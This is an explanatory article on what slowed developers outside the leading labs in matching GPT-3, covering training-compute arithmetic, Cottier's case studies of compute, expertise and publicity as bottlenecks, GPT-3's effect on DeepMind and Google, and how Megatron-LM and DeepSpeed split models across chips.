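# Compute, expertise and publicity as bottlenecks in building large language models outside the leading labs

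## What it takes to train a large language model, and how the bottlenecks were first studied

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. With enough training, it can translate, answer questions, summarise and write code. Building one from scratch takes large numbers of specialised chips, engineers who can make the chips work together, hundreds of billions of words of text and a training method that works. A few companies, the leading labs, have had all of this for years. Universities, start-ups, volunteers, state-backed institutes and large firms that started late have tried to build comparable models with less. Some succeeded within a year or two, and others stopped before they succeeded. Research into what held them back began with attempts to match OpenAI's GPT-3.

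### GPT-3 and why others wanted their own

In May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which described GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, at least ten times as many as any earlier dense model. Its design differed little from that of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and the practical gain came from scale. Until then, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of labelled examples to make it do a particular job. GPT-3 could often do the job without further training, given an instruction and 10 to 100 examples in its input. With this method it answered 71.2 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 60.5 per cent for an 11-billion-parameter model specially trained in question answering. It still did badly on some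 tests, such as judging whether one statement follows from another.

In June 2020, OpenAI put the model behind an application programming interface (API) instead of releasing the parameters. Customers send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research; most organisations could not afford to run such large models; and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused an API but could not recall a model it had given away. It said that expertise and expense kept such models in the hands of larger companies, and outside research reached much the same conclusion two years later.

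An API is enough for someone who only wants the model's answers, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to look inside the model, a firm that wants to run it on its own machines, or a developer working in Korean or Chinese, since OpenAI offered the service for English. Access was also scarce at first. By September 2020, the programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants for very few places. Anyone who wanted the parameters had to train a new model. OpenAI had published much of its method, including the number of layers and the learning rates, but not its training software or the parameters.

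### The inputs and the arithmetic of training

GPT-3 was trained on NVIDIA V100 graphics processors (GPUs) in a cluster that Microsoft provided. At two bytes each, its 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes 11 of them. Engineers therefore have to split a single model across many chips and keep them synchronized, a technique known as parallelism.

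This is a large part of what the engineers on such a project do. The GPT-3 paper lists what each of its 31 authors contributed. Six of them tuned OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models, one wrote fast low-level code for the chips, and two developed an early scheme for dividing the model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 at which one participant compared work at this scale to a particle-accelerator experiment, which also needs many people with different training.

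Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of it down to 570 gigabytes by filtering out poor and duplicate pages, then added books, Wikipedia and pages that people had linked to. A bug in one filter left some test questions in the training data. OpenAI found the mistake but did not retrain the model because a second run would have cost too much.

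The remaining inputs are knowledge of which designs and settings work and the code that implements them. Once a developer publishes these, any number of others can obtain them at almost no cost, unlike chips or engineers.

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. A simple formula gives a good estimate for a dense model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

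A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. The formula leaves out a part of the network called attention, which usually adds less than a tenth. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23, using a slightly more exact parameter count.

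A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion such operations a second. At full speed, one chip would have needed about 80 years to train GPT-3. No training run reaches full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called utilisation. The reported figure for GPT-3 is about 21 per cent, at which one V100 would have needed about 380 years and a thousand would have needed four and a half months.

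OpenAI had reason to think such a large run would be worthwhile. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's loss, a measure of its error in guessing the next token, from its size, data and training compute. The loss falls as a power law, which means that multiplying an input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. That proportion is small. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, lists a fitted exponent of 0.050 for compute, at which ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. But the curve is smooth, and GPT-3 extended it by two more orders of magnitude with little deviation. A developer who trusts the curve can estimate a model's loss before spending the money to train it, but not which abilities the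 model will have.

Scaling laws also guide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Under Kaplan's fit, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and data only as compute to the power 0.27, so a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into a bigger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, revised this advice two years after Kaplan in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with the same training compute. By the formula above, Chinchilla saw about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had seen fewer than two.

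Other groups have since confirmed the equal-growth rule, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best ratio shifts with the quality of the data. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train an even smaller model for longer, because each answer then takes less compute. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reviews research on this approach.

### Cottier's case studies

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts from the think tank Rethink Priorities, was the first detailed comparison of the groups that followed OpenAI. Ben Cottier, a research fellow in AI governance, did the research mainly between April and August 2022. Diffusion is the spread of models, code, data and know-how from one developer to others. Cottier studied it because it affects how many developers are close to the front, and so how hard they race.

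The study defines a GPT-3-like model as one that predicts text from left to right, is dense (it uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model uses only some), and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about three times that much. The 13-billion-parameter version that OpenAI trained alongside it falls short, at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is an imperfect proxy for ability because a careless developer can waste any amount of it, but Cottier used it because he had no better common measure.

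By September 2022 he had found 13 such models. He was 85 per cent confident that every one made public came from a company with machine-learning research and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. He then examined nine cases, including GPT-3. Seven fit the definition. The other two, PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, did not, but he included them because they looked like failed attempts. The project took about 500 hours and drew on interviews or correspondence with about 30 people, of whom roughly 17 had worked on large language models and 13 studied AI governance.

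Cottier sorted the influences on these projects into two kinds. Hindering factors are inputs that slowed a project when they were lacking. The largest was access to compute, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. Accelerating factors were not essential to a project but made it easier or more likely. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among these, followed by compute sponsorship (computing time, or money for it, from another party) and then open-source tools for large-scale training.

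The two rankings overlap because sponsorship supplies missing compute and a good software tool supplies some of the missing expertise. Publicity changes what people who already have the means decide to do with them, so the order of importance depends on the developer. Google and DeepMind had plenty of chips, engineers and data, but Cottier judged that they lacked the conviction that scaling up would be worth it. For groups with few resources, he ranked sponsorship as the most important factor, ahead of publicity, because enthusiasm would not have paid for a cluster. A researcher at an AI safety lab told him that the main obstacle in universities was hiring engineers to build the code, work for which doctoral students get little credit.

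### How far compute and skill can replace each other

Cottier also doubted that the two main hindering factors were fully separate, and wrote down a simple model of the trade between them:

budget = K × Q × P × D ÷ U

Q is the training compute of the final run, and P is the rental price of one operation. K allows for trial runs and failures, so a K of 2 means that the whole project uses twice the compute of the final run. D is the discount a developer gets by owning chips or renting them long-term, and U is utilisation. Skilled teams have a lower K and a higher U. Cottier thought the values below were plausible for copying GPT-3 at 2022 prices, using the A100, the chip that succeeded the V100.

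| | Leading lab | Small, less experienced team |
|---|---|---|
| K (total compute ÷ final run) | 2 | 5 |
| U (utilisation) | 50% | 30% |
| D (share of list price paid) | 0.30, owns its chips | 0.63, one-year rental |
| Resulting compute bill | about $1.0 million | about $8.6 million |

The gap is nearly ninefold for the same model. Fewer false starts and better utilisation account for a factor of about four, and cheaper access to chips for another two. Cottier concluded, in round figures, that a budget of $2 million (90% CI: $0.5–5 million) would have been enough only for the top three to seven labs, while $10 million (90% CI: $3–30 million) would have been enough for about four people with two years' experience between them. He was 70 per cent confident in his model and noted that utilisation does not really rise linearly with experience. Even a rough model like this complicates the ranking,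 because a team may run out of compute partly through lack of skill.

### Why data and algorithms ranked low

Cottier ranked data low as a bottleneck mainly because it was cheap. He estimated that producing GPT-3's raw dataset cost $660,000 (90% CI: $270,000–1.3 million), and that the compute for a typical project cost about 31 times as much. The data was public web text, and most of the other developers gathered theirs in similar ways.

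Algorithms ranked low for another reason, which is that the developers published their designs and settings in all nine cases. After the GPT-3 paper came out, copying the model required no further major discovery. Cottier estimated that a full list of settings saves a copier 8 per cent of total compute (90% CI: 1–20%). The low rank therefore reflects how freely labs published between 2020 and 2022, not the value of the ideas. Cottier calculated that Hoffmann's scaling laws alone cut the compute needed to equal GPT-3 by a factor of three. If DeepMind had kept them secret, algorithms might have ranked much higher.

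Those laws weaken the case for treating data as a minor bottleneck in later years. The cheaper way to match GPT-3's performance requires a model of about 15 billion parameters and about 1.2 trillion tokens of training data, more than twice the roughly 500 billion in OpenAI's whole dataset.

### What the evidence can bear

Cottier acknowledged weaknesses in his work. Many of his estimates span a factor of ten. He generalised from a handful of cases, all language models, and said many of his main conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The supporting database was also unfinished, and Cottier warned on its cover sheet that most cells would stay empty and that the sources were not always the best available. The cost comparisons also lean towards compute, because chips have an hourly price, while salaries don't capture how hard it is to find people who have done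 the work before.

The study also has a selection problem that more hours would not have solved. Cottier began his search with a public database of machine-learning systems and picked out the language models above his compute threshold, so he started from the successes. He learned of failures largely by asking around. Such a search misses any company that priced its own GPT-3 and decided against building it, and it may take a long time to find a project that its owner keeps quiet. For example, DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and published nothing about it for a year. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had secretly trained models of this kind, but he knew of none.

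A reader asked Cottier why image generators had spread so much faster than GPT-3, with small outfits soon matching OpenAI's DALL-E 2. He answered that one of the rivals, Stable Diffusion, had needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and used chips up to six times as efficient, so training it might have cost 1/36 as much. Another reader put more weight on engineering, arguing that although GPT-3 was the simpler design, its size forced developers to split it across many chips. The quick spread of image generators fits either explanation, because a smaller model needs less compute and less of that engineering.

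## How attention to GPT-3 moved DeepMind and Google

Unlike most of the groups that followed OpenAI, Google and DeepMind had the chips, the money and engineers who had done such work before. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017, and the company made its own AI chips. In January 2020 Google published Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters whose training took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a third of GPT-3's total. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% CI: $5–33 million), which either lab could have afforded.

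This makes the two labs a good test of Cottier's view that publicity was the main accelerating factor. GPT-3 gave them no chips or staff, so if it sped them up, it did so by changing what they knew or what they thought was worth doing.

### Able but unconvinced

People close to both labs have since said that the labs chose to hold back. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a conversation at Stanford, Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said that the company had not taken the transformer seriously enough and had underinvested in scaling compute. He added that Google was too scared to put chatbots in front of people because the chatbots "say dumb things". That fear explains why Google released so little, but not why it trained nothing like GPT-3, since it could have trained such a model without releasing it, as it did with Meena.

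*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee written after the release of ChatGPT, argues that DeepMind clearly had the ability and the resources. But DeepMind rewarded papers in elite journals, and GPT-3 was a poor fit for that. The project had no target to hit, unlike Go or protein folding, and reviewers tended to dismiss such work as "just engineering". In 2019 nobody could be sure that predicting web text more accurately would produce a useful system. *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, quotes someone who would have expected training on trillions of words to give a "pathetic" result. *Book review*, an online essay about the biography, dates DeepMind's underestimate of scaling laws to about 2019 and quotes a passage in which Hassabis and his colleagues disparage OpenAI's work as brute force without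 intelligence.

All of these accounts come from people who already knew that scaling had worked, and hindsight makes reasonable doubt look like a blunder. But at least one commentator made the same diagnosis in an online discussion soon after GPT-3 appeared, arguing that DeepMind and Google's research group did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling and that OpenAI's rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions". The commentator also predicted that they would not try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late, but DeepMind soon proved that prediction wrong.

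### A quiet paper and a loud July

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. A member of OpenAI's staff told Toby Shevlane, who was writing a doctoral thesis at Oxford on how AI labs share their research, that the company had felt the responsible course was to release "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing.

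The paper still contained the case for scale. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same amount of text, so readers could see the effect of size alone. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, highlights that average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size, and rose faster when the model was given a few examples of the task than when it was given none.

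For six weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, the public took little notice. Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1–2 per cent of their later peak until 11 July. In mid-July, early users of OpenAI's API began to post demonstrations on Twitter. Search interest jumped to 36 per cent of the peak, then peaked in the week of 19–25 July, nearly two months after the paper.

Shevlane found the same surge on Twitter. He downloaded about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned GPT-3. The number of tweets, excluding retweets, rose from close to zero to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The posts with the most likes and retweets showed GPT-3 writing working software. Shevlane could not tell whether Twitter had given him every matching tweet, but the search data follows much the same pattern. The demonstrations overshadowed the paper so much that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* says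 OpenAI unveiled the model in July 2020.

OpenAI had therefore published the information in May and drawn attention to it in July. Shevlane noted that different parts of the company had different aims. The researchers hoped to avoid a stir, but selling a commercial product required publicity.

As a share of all Google searches in a country, interest in GPT-3 was highest in China. South Korea came second, at about a third of China's level, and the United States came 17th, at 11 per cent of China's level. Companies in South Korea and China were among the first to announce models of GPT-3's size. The match is suggestive, but few people in China use Google, and those who do are unlikely to be typical.

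### Gopher and PaLM

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, in a Google data centre in Georgia. The run used 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3's. When DeepMind announced the model a year later, Fortune (2021) reported that it was significantly more accurate than similar existing models at answering questions on specialised subjects such as science and the humanities, and about as good at logic and mathematics. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that Gopher was the first language model to outperform GPT-3.

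Gopher finished training seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, which Cottier thought unusually quick for a step of that size. The speed also shows that DeepMind did not lack engineers, regardless of what its culture rewarded. The Gopher paper credits four people with splitting the model across chips, seven with organising the work into a pipeline and eight with using the hardware efficiently, though some names appear more than once.

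Google took longer. It published PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, and Cottier estimated that training had finished around November 2021, 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. By September 2021 Google already had a 137-billion-parameter language model called LaMDA-PT, but Cottier thought it was probably weaker than GPT-3.

The 11-month gap between Gopher and PaLM is hard to explain by publicity, since DeepMind and Google belonged to the same corporate group and people at both labs could read the same paper and see the same demonstrations. Cottier attributed the gap to how closely each lab had already been watching the effects of scale. He ranked OpenAI first, then DeepMind, then Google. If he is right, GPT-3 had its quickest effect where people were already partly persuaded of the value of scale. But there is little independent evidence for that order, because Cottier inferred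 it largely from when the models appeared.

### How early was GPT-3?

To measure GPT-3's effect on the two labs, Cottier first asked how surprising its arrival had been. He made three estimates of when an expert in early 2020 would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute, and averaged them.

The first came from a database of machine-learning systems compiled by Epoch, a research group. Cottier removed GPT-3 and extended the trend in training compute until it reached 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The resulting date depended heavily on which systems he included and where he started the line. Five versions gave dates from February 2021 to October 2026, or 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months after GPT-3's actual date by his count. A weighted average came to 25 months. Cottier thought this was too late, since the lines mostly describe an average notable system, and an expert would have expected the most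 expensive systems to reach that amount of compute sooner.

His second estimate allowed for the fact that language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend line gave for their date, as Meena had. He therefore looked for when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. Compute on that line grew by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold increase took 15 months. Subtracting those 15 months from the earlier answer of 17 months leaves a gap of two months.

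The third estimate, 12 months, rests on one remark by a researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety lab. Cottier weighted the three at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

He rounded this to 11 months (90% CI: 5–17). Different weights give quite different answers.

| Weights (average trend, upper range, researcher) | Months early |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 (Cottier's choice) | 10.9 |
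| One third each | 13.0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 15.5 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Cottier's weights, leaving out the 75-month trend line | 9.2 |

Cottier thought the second estimate was closest to what he wanted to know, and on that estimate alone GPT-3 was almost on time. But more than two-thirds of the 11 months comes from the first estimate, which he trusted less. Moving a tenth of the weight from the second estimate to the first adds 2.3 months.

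The confidence interval is also too narrow. Cottier gave each estimate a margin of 10 months either way, the standard deviation of four of the five trend results. One standard deviation covers only about 68 per cent of a normal distribution, and covering 90 per cent would take a margin of about 16 months. The combined range of 5–17 months also holds only if the errors in the three estimates are independent, and Cottier acknowledged that they are not, because the first two use the same data. Correcting the margin but still treating the errors as independent widens the range to about 1–21 months. Keeping his margin but treating the errors as perfectly correlated gives almost the same range.

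### From 11 months to six

Cottier used the 11 months as a starting point to estimate how much time GPT-3 took off work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google. He settled on six months (90% CI: 1–18 months), using judgement rather than a formula. He lowered the estimate because a former Google engineer had told him that GPT-3 was no surprise, and because the compute trends did not fully reflect the growing interest in language models since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published BERT. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans in 2020.

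This step is weaker than the arithmetic before it. A model's lead over a trend measures how far its developer outspent expectations, but it doesn't directly show how other developers reacted. They might have ignored GPT-3, in which case the speed-up would be zero however early it came. Or they might have dropped other projects to pursue work they would otherwise have left alone for years.

Cottier also gave the same estimate of six months, with the same interval, for how long any other developer would have taken to reach GPT-3's abilities if OpenAI had not published its papers. The two answers could differ, because DeepMind already had a project under way and might have got there on its own well before Google did.

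### What the witnesses said

Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, was the best-placed source on DeepMind, which he had joined from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that his colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, because they wanted to use them in AI alignment research, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This is good evidence that GPT-3 had some effect on DeepMind, though Irving did not quantify it. The Gopher paper supports his account in a general way by naming GPT-3 as an inspiration.

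The unnamed researcher at the safety lab said that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction "about a year earlier" than they would have gone otherwise, though it was hard to know for sure. Other groups were already training larger models every few months, the researcher said, but not everyone could see that scale was the main ingredient. Cottier used this remark both as the 12-month estimate of how early GPT-3 was and as evidence for the speed-up, so the two uses are not independent evidence.

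Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research who had worked with language models, disagreed that GPT-3's size and performance had surprised leading researchers. Turc told Cottier that the model was "impressive from an engineering point of view", but that somebody would inevitably have reached that scale. Turc said Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI did, though it might not have made it a priority.

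Others who followed the field closely remember it differently. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from more parameters and data. In the online essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits being surprised that the gains did not tail off. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 people widely thought scaling was "a very silly thing to do", and that OpenAI had destroyed that belief.

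Turc and Irving can both be right, because a manager allocating thousands of chips might have learned from GPT-3 that the approach was worth the money, even if an engineer who already expected bigger models to work better would have learned little. Cottier's question was about researchers, but Turc's remark about priorities suggests that a lack of research knowledge was not what held Google back.

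### Paper, publicity or inside knowledge

Even if GPT-3 did speed up the two labs, it could have done so in at least three ways. Staff might have heard about the model before publication, read the paper in May, or noticed the excitement in July. Cottier could not separate their effects. He asked Irving about the organisational push, but Irving did not make clear which of the three he meant.

The timing of Gopher doesn't show whether DeepMind was responding to the GPT-3 paper or to the publicity that followed. Training began in November 2020, more than five months after the paper and more than three months after public interest peaked. A well-equipped lab with a project already under way could have prepared a training run in either period.

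DeepMind and Google could also plausibly have had inside knowledge of GPT-3 before its paper was published. Cottier estimated that OpenAI had finished training the model by October 2019, seven months before the paper. At least two developers at leading labs agreed, in informal conversation with him, that news of unpublished work sometimes passes between labs. Researchers who change employers also bring a sense of which approaches are promising, even if they reveal nothing confidential.

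The scaling-law paper is a better test of the effect of publication alone. Kaplan and colleagues posted their formulas on 23 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimated that a developer already working at the scale of GPT-2 would have had just enough time in those four months to use the formulas to produce a model comparable to GPT-3, with two months to prepare, one to train and one to evaluate and publish. After GPT-3, no similar model appeared in public until May 2021, when the South Korean company Naver announced HyperClova.

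Cottier took the long silence as a sign that no rival had a similar model nearly ready in May 2020. This is weak evidence, since DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year. But the silence fits the view that few people act on a published formula until they see what it can produce. Cottier concluded that attention to information matters as much for diffusion as publishing it does.

However, the scaling-law paper does not prove that the July publicity was decisive. The GPT-3 paper reported the measured abilities of a working model, which the formulas could not supply. That might have been enough to persuade a cautious research director who never looked at Twitter. Crediting the publicity would require knowing when DeepMind and Google approved their projects and what their managers had read by then. Without such records, it is just as hard to measure how later attention to OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1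 affected rival labs.

### Why the labs delayed publication

OpenAI and DeepMind both waited longer than they needed to before disclosing their models. Cottier assumed that evaluating a large model and writing it up takes about three months. On that basis, OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. The nine-month figure may be too high, because the Gopher paper compares the model with earlier results on more than 120 tasks, which could easily have taken longer than three months.

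The staff member whom Shevlane interviewed said that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about the race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The staff member also described the wait as tense, because another lab might publish first. OpenAI evidently thought that news of the model could change what other developers did. It also wanted the credit, which limited how long it would wait.

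DeepMind's motive for delaying the Gopher paper is less certain. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had withheld the code, data and parameters to limit the spread of things that could be harmful "if not aligned further". Cottier guessed that the lab had held back the paper for the same reason, but Irving did not say so.

Cottier thought it likely that both delays significantly slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models. For Gopher, his reasons were GPT-3's large effect on other developers and the practical training advice in the Gopher paper. The first reason depends on the six-month estimate. If GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by only one month, the low end of Cottier's range, news of a second such model would probably have changed little. The second doesn't depend on that estimate, because a developer who had already decided to build a large model could have used the advice even if Gopher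 had received no publicity.

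## Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed: shared software for training across many chips

OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's design, but a developer who set out to match the model in 2020 could not get the code that had spread it across many chips. NVIDIA and Microsoft had already begun releasing free software for that job, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Cottier ranked such open-source tools third among his accelerating factors. How much they helped depends on how hard it is to spread a model across chips without them and how much of that work they leave to the user.

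### Why one model needs dozens of chips

GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes, but training the model takes at least eight times as much memory. At Microsoft, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what the chips have to hold for each parameter. The parameter takes two bytes. Its gradient, which shows how to change the parameter to reduce the error, takes another two. The optimiser, the procedure that makes the changes, needs a more precise copy of the parameter, a running average of its past gradients and a running measure of how much they vary, at four bytes each:

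2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter

Training a model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 35 chips of 80 gigabytes each, or 88 of the 32-gigabyte V100s that OpenAI used. Even GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion parameters take up only 3 gigabytes, needs 24 gigabytes for training.

The chips also need memory for activations, the intermediate results of every layer, which they keep until they have computed the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations for GPT-2 at about 60 gigabytes when the model processes 32 passages of a thousand tokens at once. Developers usually discard most activations and recompute them when needed, which cuts the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but adds a third to the computation.

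Memory sets only the minimum number of chips. Even if 35 A100s could hold GPT-3 and run at half their peak speed, they would take about 22 months to train it. A developer who wants the model within weeks needs hundreds more, and has to keep all of them busy.

### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism is the simplest method. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, the text used for one update. The chips then average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. They need to do this only once per update, but the method saves no memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that on 32-gigabyte chips it ran out of memory on models with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

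Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this with little communication between them. Part of each layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result and multiplies by a second matrix. The chips divide the first matrix by columns, so each chip computes complete sums for its share of the results and can apply the function without communicating. Each chip then multiplies its results by the matching rows of the second matrix, and the chips add their outputs together at the end. If they divided the first matrix by rows instead, each chip would have only part of every sum, and they would have to add the parts together before applying the function.

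With a similar split for attention, each layer needs two exchanges between chips on the way forward and two on the way back. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it needs 384 exchanges for each portion of text, and the chips mostly have to wait for each one. The delay is tolerable inside a server, where eight or sixteen chips share very fast links. But when Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers, each V100 ran at less than 5 per cent of its peak.

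Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different chips. Each chip passes its activations only to the next one, so the method works well over the slower links between servers. However, the last chip has nothing to do until the first portion of text reaches it, and the first chip runs out of work before the others have finished. Developers reduce this waste by cutting the batch into small pieces, called microbatches, that follow one another through the pipeline:

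idle time ÷ useful time = (stages − 1) ÷ microbatches

With 8 stages, idle time equals 88 per cent of useful time when there are 8 microbatches and 11 per cent when there are 64. But more microbatches usually mean a larger batch, and beyond a certain size a larger batch makes the model learn more slowly from the same text.

Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced ZeRO, which removes the duplication from data parallelism. The chips still process different text, but each permanently stores only a share of the 16 bytes per parameter. Splitting the storage this way is called sharding, and developers can choose how much to shard. The figures below are for a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 chips.

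| What the chips share out | Memory per chip | Communication, compared with plain data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB | the same |
| Optimiser data | 31.4 GB | the same |
| Optimiser data and gradients | 16.6 GB | the same |
| Optimiser data, gradients and parameters | 1.9 GB | 1.5 times |

A model of GPT-3's size needs either the last option or a combination of methods. If 1,024 chips shared the optimiser data and gradients but each kept all the parameters, every chip would still need about 352 gigabytes of memory. Sharing the parameters too would reduce that to 2.7 gigabytes per chip, but each chip would have to fetch every layer's parameters from the others once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass.

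### Why combining them takes specialists

Eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, April 2021) explained how to combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. It recommended tensor parallelism within each server, pipeline parallelism across servers until the model fits, and data parallelism for any remaining chips. For example, the team ran a 146-billion-parameter model on 1,536 A100s. They spread each layer over 8 chips and split the pipeline into 8 stages, so one copy of the model took 64 chips and 24 copies fit.

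These choices are difficult because each affects the others. Splitting each layer over more chips allows a shorter pipeline with less idle time, but it increases communication and leaves each chip with smaller multiplications, which run less efficiently. Larger microbatches make the multiplications more efficient but leave fewer microbatches to fill the pipeline. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed, even with fast links between servers.

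Narayanan and colleagues also compared their recipe with full ZeRO sharding on a model of GPT-3's size. On 384 chips, training would have taken 84 days with their recipe and 90 with ZeRO. On 1,536 chips, it would have taken 23 days with their recipe and 74 with ZeRO. The comparison somewhat favours NVIDIA's recipe, because the researchers kept the batch size fixed and did not combine ZeRO with tensor parallelism. Even so, a team that kept using ZeRO this way could have doubled its cluster from 768 to 1,536 chips without training any faster.

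Narayanan and colleagues reported 52 per cent of peak speed for their largest model, which had a trillion parameters and ran on 3,072 A100s. The figure is about 39 per cent without the operations that chips repeat to save memory. They estimated that training GPT-3 would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s, at about 34 per cent of peak, again without the repeated operations. That is about four times as fast as a thousand V100s at the utilisation reported for OpenAI's run. The A100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5 and better utilisation for a factor of 1.6. Some of the better utilisation may also come from the hardware, since an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold more of the model.

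### Who built on the two tools

NVIDIA released Megatron-LM in September 2019, along with a paper by Shoeybi and colleagues on an 8.3-billion-parameter model trained on 512 chips. Their method needed only a few extra communication steps in PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, whereas earlier systems required developers to rewrite their models. Microsoft released ZeRO as part of DeepSpeed and used it to train its own 17-billion-parameter model.

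The two companies later combined their tools to train the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* explains that no single form of parallelism was efficient enough at that size. Pipeline parallelism, for instance, needs perfectly balanced stages, which Microsoft considered impossible at that scale.

Groups that had not written the software soon adopted it. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how EleutherAI fitted a 20-billion-parameter model onto 12 servers, each with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state alone would have filled all 320 gigabytes in a server. EleutherAI cut this to about 100 gigabytes per server by splitting the optimiser data among the 12 servers. Each server could then hold a whole copy of the model, with every layer split over two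 chips and the layers divided into a four-stage pipeline. EleutherAI used the slower links between servers only for data parallelism.

Meta used a different approach for OPT-175B, its attempt to copy GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with Fully Sharded Data Parallel, a Meta tool that splits all the training state across chips, as ZeRO can. Cottier lists OPT-175B among the models trained with DeepSpeed in one place but calls it the exception in another.

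BigScience, an international research collaboration, used both tools to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model. According to *BLOOM* (2022), Megatron-LM supplied the model code, tensor parallelism and data loading, and DeepSpeed supplied ZeRO and pipeline parallelism. *FLM-101B* (2023) describes how a team trained a 101-billion-parameter model on 192 A800 chips, using data, tensor and pipeline parallelism together with Megatron-LM's own optimiser sharding.

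| Model | Chips | Trillion operations per second per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 | 117 | 38% |
| OPT-175B | 992 | up to 147 | 47% |
| BLOOM | 384 | up to 156 | 50% |
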